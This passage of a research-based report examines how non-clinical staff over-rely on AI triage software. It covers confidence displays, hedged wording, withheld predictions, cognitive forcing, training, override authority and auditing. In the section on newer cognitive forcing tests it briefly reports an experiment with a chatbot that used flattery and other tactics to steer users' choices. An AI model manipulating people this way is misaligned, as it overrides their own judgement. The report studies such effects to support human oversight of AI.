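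People without clinical training may not respond to explanations as designers expect. Indian health workers, for example, mistook highlighted areas of a baby's body for the parts that had jaundice. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, asked 1,511 online participants to predict whether speed-dating couples would want a second date. Explanations did not reliably move participants' predictions closer to the AI's. Telling participants the real outcome after each prediction did, but barely improved their accuracy, partly because some overshot the AI's advice and others went against it.

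A more promising format for receptionists is a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have changed the software's answer. The man's form might include the note "This would be urgent if the patient had pain on exertion." The receptionist would then know what to look for, and would find it in his message. In another experiment in the imaging review, 118 non-experts understood counterfactual explanations better than two alternatives. They also trusted the counterfactual explanations more, which could be a drawback. The review does not report whether they caught more mistakes.

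### Confidence figures

A confidence figure helps only if it matches how often the software is right. If it does, the figure is calibrated, so about 90 of every 100 labels marked "90% confident" are correct. A practice can check this by having clinicians review a sample of forms without seeing the labels. In this invented check, they review 1,000:

| Confidence shown | Forms | Correct labels expected | Correct labels found | Actual accuracy |
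|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 570 | 564 | 94% |
| 80% | 300 | 240 | 195 | 65% |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 61 | 61% |

The highest and lowest confidence figures are about right, but the middle one is far too high. Suppose the practice tells receptionists to check any label with a confidence below 70%. They will check 100 forms, 39 of them with wrong labels, and skip another 105 wrong labels in the middle group. If the software showed 65% for that group instead of 80%, they would have to check 400 forms, but these would include 144 of the 180 wrong labels.

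A confidence figure can be well calibrated and still not help staff decide what to check. The software in this example is right on 820 of the 1,000 forms, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it showed "82%" on every one, but receptionists could not tell which forms were more likely to be wrong. A calibrated figure can also sound safer than it is. For example, "Routine, 95% confident" means that one in 20 such patients needs help sooner.

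The screen could instead show "Of 20 requests like this, 1 was urgent". Rollwagen and colleagues describe a skin cancer screening experiment by Cao and colleagues in which showing uncertainty as a frequency helped people rely on the AI more appropriately.

Charts seem to work less well. The nurse-scheduling prototype also forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. Some versions showed a pale band around the forecast line that was wider when the forecast was less certain, and participants could open a note explaining this. They were very good at identifying the days when the shift plan needed changing, with average F1 scores of 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. When Rollwagen and colleagues asked which days had the most or least certain forecasts, the scores were only 0.28 to 0.50.

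The bands also lowered participants' confidence in their own decisions, from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale. The drop would be useful if people became less confident when they were more likely to be wrong, but the researchers found no significant link between confidence and performance. With only 16 participants, they could have missed a real link.

A confidence figure may not change what staff do, even if they understand it. The Swedish ambulance dispatchers, for instance, followed high-confidence and low-confidence recommendations about equally often.

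General information about a model's quality can also lead people to trust it more without understanding how it was tested. Hussain and colleagues asked 32 physicians to choose treatments for invented cancer patients, using results from a simulated clinical trial and predictions from a simulated machine-learning model. When the two conflicted, most physicians moved towards the treatment the model favoured, often before they had seen how it was trained or tested. After seeing those details, they rated the model as more reliable but mostly could not describe the testing. A notice about a triage tool's overall accuracy might similarly reassure receptionists without helping them judge a particular form.

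### Hedges in plain language

Language models can also express doubt in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 4% of answers that began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% with "I'm sure it's". Developers therefore need to test each phrase on users and match it to how often the software is right, as they would with a numerical confidence score.

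*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on hedges in health advice. In September 2023, 404 online workers in the United States answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a supposed AI search engine, four of which were wrong. Half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" for some participants, and with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems" for others. Everyone could look things up online.

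| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person hedges significantly improved accuracy, mainly because people accepted fewer wrong answers. The smaller improvement with impersonal hedges could have been due to chance.

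The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. In the first-person group, participants were about as accurate on answers without a hedge (73.6%) as on answers with one (75.7%). The hedges may therefore have worked as a general reminder to be careful. Participants also reported searching the internet themselves more often when an answer had a first-person hedge (34% of cases, compared with 23%).

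Hedging removed most of the harm from bad advice but did not make the AI useful, since people without the AI did just as well. Half of the advice in this experiment was wrong, so doubting it usually helped. If a triage tool is right nine times out of ten, random hedges would mostly make staff recheck correct labels. The first-person hedges also made participants less willing to use the system, which could reduce uptake.

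On the man's form, the label might become "I'm not sure, but this looks routine." A receptionist cannot search the internet to find out whether his pain is dangerous. This wording would help him only if it led her to read the form again, phone him or ask a clinician.

### When the system withholds its advice

Software can also withhold a prediction when it is likely to be wrong, a method called selective prediction. In theory, people then decide as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this on 259 American hospital clinicians, again using patients with respiratory failure (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, 2025). Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of those six, the model was wrong about at least one of the three possible diagnoses. One group saw these wrong predictions, while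 the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in their place, along with the model's remaining predictions.

| Treatment decisions | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

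Withholding the wrong predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments. However, clinicians still missed about as many treatments as colleagues who saw the wrong predictions, and significantly more than clinicians working without AI.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though everyone in the withholding group had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The remaining predictions may also have drawn attention away from the missing one. For example, if the model rated heart failure as likely and gave no rating for pneumonia, a clinician might treat only the heart failure.

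The same could happen on a receptionist's screen. The software might suggest a pharmacist and a text reply for the man with indigestion but leave the urgency blank. If urgent forms normally carry a coloured flag, a form with no flag looks much like a routine one. A safer display might show "Urgency not assessed" in its own colour and keep the form near the top of the list until someone had read it. Nobody appears to have tested such a display with receptionists.

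Less-trained staff may benefit more when a model withholds wrong predictions. Among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, and withholding them recovered 13 of those points. Among physicians, accuracy fell by 10 points and withholding recovered only 2. Experience with decision support tools may matter too. When the model withheld a prediction, the rate of missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool, but by only 2 points among those who had. These comparisons were exploratory, and the experienced group also differed in age and profession. Still, a practice that is new to AI triage should watch for missed urgent requests in the first few months.

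The experiment also gave selective prediction an unrealistic advantage. The researchers knew the right diagnoses and used them to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. Real software has to estimate when it is likely to be wrong, so it would still show some wrong predictions.

Language models differ greatly in how often they guess when they do not know an answer, according to tests that the company Artificial Analysis published in October and November 2026. The tests did not involve triage, but they suggest that two tools with the same screen and different models could leave very different numbers of labels blank.

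### Instructions and descriptions

The software could show the receptionist an instruction, such as "book routine", or only a finding, such as "no warning signs found in the text", and leave the decision to her. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested these two kinds of wording on 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line about men in mental health emergencies. For each one, they had to send medical help, or call the police if they thought the man might become violent.

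Some participants saw instructions such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a descriptive flag, "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", or no flag if the model did not predict violence. The researchers had trained one version of the model to recommend the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The table shows how much advice to call the police changed the odds that participants did so, where 1 means no effect.

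| Type of advice | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction from the unbiased model | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Instruction from the biased model | 2.82 | 3.82 |
| Flag from the unbiased model | 1.57 | 1.18 |
| Flag from the biased model | 0.87 | 0.99 |

If non-experts would otherwise have called the police in 30% of cases, an odds ratio of 3.82 would raise that to about 62%. Biased instructions made both groups more likely to call the police for African-American and Muslim men. They showed no such bias when they saw flags or got no AI advice.

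Adam and colleagues conclude that people can still correct a model's mistakes when its advice is worded as a description. But even the unbiased model's flags had no clear effect on non-experts, so descriptive wording may have protected them only because they ignored it. If so, it would not help receptionists who miss many urgent requests on their own and need correct advice. The experiment also varied how often advice appeared, not only its wording, since instructions appeared on every call and flags only on some.

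A description can also favour certain goals and values, as *Owning Decisions* argues. For example, someone has to decide what counts as a warning sign. "No warning signs found in the text" is also a reassurance, which Adam and colleagues did not test. It would be false on the man's form. The software could instead quote his words about the stairs and his jaw beside the label. This would show the receptionist the evidence, but only if the software had picked out the right words.

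### Four features proposed for general practice

Alamoudi and colleagues propose four features for AI triage in general practice: a short list of the main reasons for raising a request's urgency, an indication of uncertainty, an "override required" prompt for high-risk borderline cases, and safety-netting text (advice to patients on what to do if their problem gets worse) that fits the reasons for the decision.

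Researchers have tested explanations and statements of uncertainty on people without clinical training, though apparently not on receptionists using a triage tool. The evidence for explanations is weak. A list of reasons for raising urgency would also be empty on a form wrongly labelled "routine", where staff need it most. The evidence for stating uncertainty is better, particularly for first-person hedges, provided that staff can act on the doubt.

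None of these experiments tested the override prompt or the safety-netting text on non-clinical users. The prompt resembles methods that make people decide before they see the advice, so it would change how receptionists work as well as what they see. Safety-netting can help a patient even after the receptionist has accepted a wrong label.

But text that fits the software's reasons could repeat its mistake. If the software has labelled the man's problem as indigestion, the text might advise him to get in touch again if the tablets don't help. He needs to know that chest pain spreading to the jaw is a reason to call an ambulance. It would be safer to give every patient with chest or upper abdominal pain the same emergency advice, however the software has labelled the problem.

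Alamoudi and colleagues also want explanations to be stable, so that nearly identical requests produce consistent reasons. A practice could test this before using a tool by submitting the man's request several times with small changes in wording. If the reasons change when "climbing the stairs" becomes "going upstairs", receptionists should not rely on the explanations.

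## Organising the work so that staff check recommendations

Even with a better screen, receptionists need time to read the form and permission to disagree with the software's label. A practice can also change how work is organised, starting with when staff see the software's advice. Most experiments on such changes used members of the public or students, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen at a reception desk.

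### Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think about a problem before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where it includes checklists and the "diagnostic time-out". AI software can ask users for their own answer first, make them wait, or hide its advice until they ask for it.

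Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested all three in *To Trust or to Think*. They analysed the answers of 199 online workers in the United States, who were shown photographs of meals and asked to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button, wait 30 seconds or give their own answer before seeing them.

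| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps clearly reduced over-reliance, and the three designs did not differ significantly. But people working without AI still did much better on the meals that the AI got wrong.

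Forcing also did not improve accuracy overall, probably because people used good advice less. Judging by the averages, when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time without a forcing step and 67% with one. That drop may be due to chance, but it would matter at a desk where the software is usually right. If 50 of 1,000 labels were wrong and the same percentages held, forcing would produce about 10 more correct decisions on those 50 and about 48 fewer on the other 950. Forcing would be worthwhile only if the mistakes it prevented were much more harmful than the ones it caused.

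Participants rated the systems with forcing steps as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They were also slightly, but not significantly, less keen to use them often. *An Experimental Comparison* describes the most effective designs as "frustrating, complex, or cumbersome", which is stronger than these ratings suggest. When the advice was wrong, people tended to perform best with the systems they liked least, so preference is again a poor guide to safety.

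Buçinca and colleagues concluded that cognitive forcing mainly helped people who enjoy mental effort, a trait called need for cognition, but the evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 29% among people high in the trait and from 9% to 26% among the rest. Only the first group also improved significantly on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement.

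### Newer tests of cognitive forcing

Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods that improved appropriate reliance, but several recent results are less encouraging. In a study of decisions about mental health emergencies made with a biased AI, cognitive forcing did not reduce the bias (Vejandla et al., 2026, cited in *AI Watchdog*, 2026).

*AI Watchdog* also reports a new experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used flattery and other tactics to steer their choices. Without any protection, participants went along with the chatbot 71.7% of the time. A warning during the conversation reduced this to 53.7%, but the same warning had no detectable benefit when it also required a written reply. Each version had only 30 participants, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and a manipulative chatbot is different from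 a triage tool that is sometimes wrong. Still, these results are a reason to try a simple warning before a more demanding step.

*Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, notes that forcing even made automation bias worse in some studies. The effect may depend on how much time people have. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes an experiment in which early access to a language model helped people think critically under time pressure but could harm their thinking when they had enough time. A receptionist with a long queue is closer to the time-pressure condition.

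### What checking costs at a busy desk

If a practice receives 300 requests a day, a 30-second wait on each would take two and a half hours of staff time. Receptionists would probably answer the phone during the wait instead of thinking about the form. Applying the wait to only 30 of the requests would take 15 minutes. Buçinca and colleagues suggest reserving forcing for the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision.

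It is difficult to choose which cases should require a first answer from staff. A practice could require one whenever the software gives low confidence, but this would miss mistakes the software makes with high confidence. It could exempt prescription requests, but would then miss a man who asks for indigestion tablets and mentions pain in his jaw. A safer rule would require a first answer whenever worrying words appear anywhere on the form, whatever the patient is asking for and whatever the label. Requiring one for a few randomly chosen forms as well would help to show what the rule misses.

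Unlike a wait, asking the receptionist for an answer first also records what she thought before she saw the label. The practice could then calculate both measures of reliance for those forms. However, she may stick to her first answer, as the dermatologists seem to have done.

A practice also needs to decide what the tool is for. *Algorithm Reliance*, a study by Snyder, Keppler and Leider with about 400 participants, examined how people use algorithms when serving customers. According to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*, participants were reluctant to use recommendations to make fast decisions. How quickly they accepted a suggestion depended on their workload and how much they trusted the algorithm's accuracy, so adding an algorithm did not always make them faster.

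Keppler recommends that managers decide whether an algorithm is mainly meant to speed up work or to make it more accurate. Many practices will want both, but if a manager cuts reception hours because of a new tool, staff are unlikely to read every form as carefully as before. One compromise is to use the tool to save time on requests such as sick notes and changes of address, and to improve accuracy whenever a patient describes a symptom. Staff would still have to notice symptoms on forms that looked administrative.

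### Training on the tool's own mistakes

Many receptionists start with little training in handling requests of any kind. In early 2022, Health Education England (2023) surveyed general practice staff and found that 65.6% of the non-clinical respondents had received no such training in about two years. Of the 238 who supervised colleagues doing this work, 30 had been trained to supervise it. The respondents volunteered, and more than half of the non-clinical ones were practice managers, so the figures may not represent receptionists in general. They most often wanted to learn how to recognise red flags, meaning symptoms that need urgent attention. This would help them catch the software's mistakes as well as their own.

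Warning staff that the AI makes errors may also help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 students to diagnose an invented disease from the colours of cells. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on 10 of 60 samples, always on samples with the same mix of colours. The researchers told one group that 20% of the AI's advice was wrong, told another that 80% was correct, and gave a third no figure. In the second half of the assisted task, the group told that 20% was wrong made significantly fewer errors on those samples than the group given no figure.

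Vicente and Matute found no significant difference between the groups told the AI was "20% wrong" and "80% correct", so either wording might work, although they conclude that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy. The group given no figure estimated the AI's error rate fairly accurately, at 22%, but still followed its bad advice, so knowing the error rate evidently does not show people which recommendations are wrong. In a later experiment, even people who had read a general warning made more errors with the AI than people who worked without it.

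Receptionists would probably learn more from seeing the tool's mistakes. A trainer could show them 20 real, anonymised forms that their own tool had wrongly marked "routine". If several patients had described heart problems as indigestion, staff would know to look for that. No experiment in this literature appears to have tested such a session with receptionists, and the examples would go out of date whenever the supplier changed the model.

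General training in avoiding errors of judgement has had mixed results among clinicians working without AI. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which such training made mental health professionals more accurate on written cases. In another study, training in cognitive forcing did not reduce medical students' errors.

Helping to set up the tool could make staff less likely to question its advice. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a paper on eye doctors' views of AI support, cites an experiment in which people who believed they had customised a system followed its advice more, whether it was right or wrong. Receptionists' suggestions may well improve a triage tool, but those who helped design it may not be the ones who check its recommendations most carefully.

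### Simulated calls and feedback

Simulations let staff practise on dangerous cases without risk to patients. Chen and Ma (2026), in *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI*, describe a system for training emergency call-takers in Nashville. A language model plays the caller over an ordinary telephone line, and trainers can choose the emergency and the caller's age, emotional state and command of English. Software checks the trainee's questions and instructions against 1,651 requirements and explains which ones the trainee missed. In tests on 1,244 real calls, its assessments matched experts' assessments about 95% of the time.

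Over six months, 190 people completed 1,120 sessions. Trainees could report errors in the software, and reviewers found that 28% of the reported errors were the trainee's own mistakes. One trainee, for example, had asked for an address but had not verified it. At first, the feedback listed only failures. After the developers added what trainees had done well, the completion rate for sessions with very complex scenarios rose from 76% to 89%.

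Chen and Ma did not measure whether the training improved performance on live calls. The training also taught people to follow a protocol, whereas a receptionist using AI must sometimes question the software. A practice could adapt the training by displaying a wrong AI label during some simulated calls. For example, the caller might ask for indigestion tablets and mention the pain in his jaw only if the receptionist asks about other symptoms. The scoring should also penalise receptionists who reject correct labels, because otherwise they could pass by rejecting every label.

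Staff also need to find out what happened to real patients. A clinician who sees the patient could press a button to record whether the appointment came too late, at about the right time or sooner than necessary. This would still miss a patient who got a "routine" label and went to hospital instead, so the practice should also follow up a random sample of accepted labels. Feedback does not guarantee better judgement, as the nurses in the pilot study learned the right answer after every case and still accepted half of the wrong recommendations.

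### Authority to disagree

A receptionist who spots a mistake needs someone to tell. *Safe telephone triage* (2023), guidance from MDDUS, a British organisation that gives doctors legal support, advises practices to give staff clear rules for passing a request to a clinician. It adds that whether this works can depend on how available and approachable individual doctors and nurses are. Many practices already have a duty clinician who supports reception.

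MDDUS also says that non-clinical staff should never have to make clinical decisions. Read strictly, this covers accepting a label as well as changing one, because a receptionist who accepts "routine" helps decide how long a patient with symptoms will wait. A practice could follow the advice by letting receptionists process labels under clinician-approved rules and having the duty clinician decide doubtful cases.

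The safest arrangement is probably to let receptionists raise a label freely but allow only clinicians to lower one. Raising a label should take one click, like approving it, and require no written reason. In *SimClinician* (2025), a simulation of psychologists working with AI, making it even slightly harder to depart from the AI's recommendation increased agreement with it. A simulation is weak evidence about real staff, but the result fits what researchers know about people's tendency to accept default options.

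Letting receptionists freely override recommendations would increase over-triage. If they unnecessarily raised the urgency of 15 requests a day and each led to a 10-minute appointment, the practice would lose two and a half hours of clinicians' time. If the duty clinician instead spent a minute looking at each form, this would take 15 minutes. A receptionist who raises the urgency of far more requests than her colleagues may need help with red flags, or she may be catching mistakes that they miss. The practice should find out which is true before discouraging her.

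### Accountability for the decision

Accountability can reduce automation bias, at least in the laboratory. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students on a simulated flying task made fewer automation bias errors when the experimenters held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. The students faced no legal risk, and a receptionist who could lose her job over a complaint may respond differently.

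Workers who fear blame may feel safer following the software than overruling it. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* suggests that clinicians may defer more to AI when they worry about defending a decision, although it describes the direct evidence from psychiatry as limited. The effect probably depends on what managers ask after something goes wrong. If they demand a reason for every override but never for an acceptance, staff will learn to accept recommendations. Managers could instead ask what the receptionist saw on the form, whether the receptionist accepted the recommendation or overrode it.

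Each session should also have a named clinician who is responsible for decisions about urgency. Otherwise the receptionist may assume that the software has checked the form, while the doctor assumes that the receptionist has. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, notes that the law has not settled how to divide responsibility between the clinician, the developer and the institution when AI contributes to harm. A practice can still decide which doctor the receptionist should call. That doctor needs time to look at doubtful forms, or they could be blamed for mistakes they had no chance to prevent.

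### How to audit reliance

The most useful figure for a practice is the share of wrong labels that its staff catch. The number of wrong labels it must examine is

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

where *p* is the share caught, *d* is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. The practice doesn't know *p* in advance, so it should assume 50%, which gives the largest answer. For a margin of 10 percentage points, *n* is about 96. If 5% of labels are wrong, clinicians must review about 1,920 requests to find that many.

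| Share of labels that are wrong | Requests to review, margin of 10 points | Requests to review, margin of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 960 | 240 |
| 5% | 1,920 | 480 |
| 2% | 4,800 | 1,200 |
| 1% | 9,600 | 2,400 |

At two minutes a form, 1,920 reviews would take 64 hours. Widening the margin of error to 20 points would cut this to 16 hours and could still distinguish staff who catch 80% of wrong labels from staff who catch 30%. Neighbouring practices could combine their results, although the average might hide one practice whose staff catch almost nothing. The most dangerous errors are the hardest to audit. If only 1% of labels are urgent requests wrongly marked "routine", estimating the share of these errors that staff catch to within 10 points would take 9,600 reviews.

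The audit sample must include labels that staff accepted, because a practice that reviews only overrides will not find the mistakes staff missed. Reviewers should judge each form before they see the label or the receptionist's decision, or they may defer to the software too. The audit cannot show how many of the missed errors the software caused. To measure that, the practice would have to hide the label on some forms.

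Testing staff with planted errors takes less work than finding real ones. *The extended hollowed mind*, a paper on knowledge and AI, proposes measuring how often people correct errors that researchers have put into AI advice. A practice could create 96 wrongly labelled forms from invented patients and get the same precision as it would by searching through 1,920 real forms. It would also need to include correctly labelled forms so that staff could not pass by rejecting every label.

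A practice should never put a deliberately wrong label on a real patient's form. Even forms for invented patients take up staff time, and one that reached the appointment book could take a slot from a real patient. A separate training system avoids that risk, but staff would know it was a test and probably take more care. Invented patients also have no history at the practice, so the test would miss mistakes that receptionists catch because they know the person. Managers should tell staff in advance that tests will happen and should not use the results for discipline, because that would encourage receptionists to mark everything urgent.

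### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A receptionist who is not allowed to change a label or refer it to someone else would not have that authority.

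The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that classifies emergency calls, sets priorities for sending help, or triages emergency patients. The list would cover an alert like the one in Copenhagen. A tool that sorts ordinary requests to a general practice is not clearly on the list, but it may still be high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside certification.

The original Act applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so buyers in the EU should check the current text for the date that applies to their tool. The Act does not govern practices in England, but suppliers that also sell in the EU must comply with it there.

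Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation does not define adequate human supervision. A practice could let its receptionists override the software and still not know whether they catch its mistakes.

England has two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy it. Both require a process for managing clinical risk, a hazard log, and a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician. Neither sets a minimum share of errors that staff must catch, but a practice could enter "receptionist accepts a wrong 'routine' label" in its hazard log and use an audit to check whether its safeguards work.
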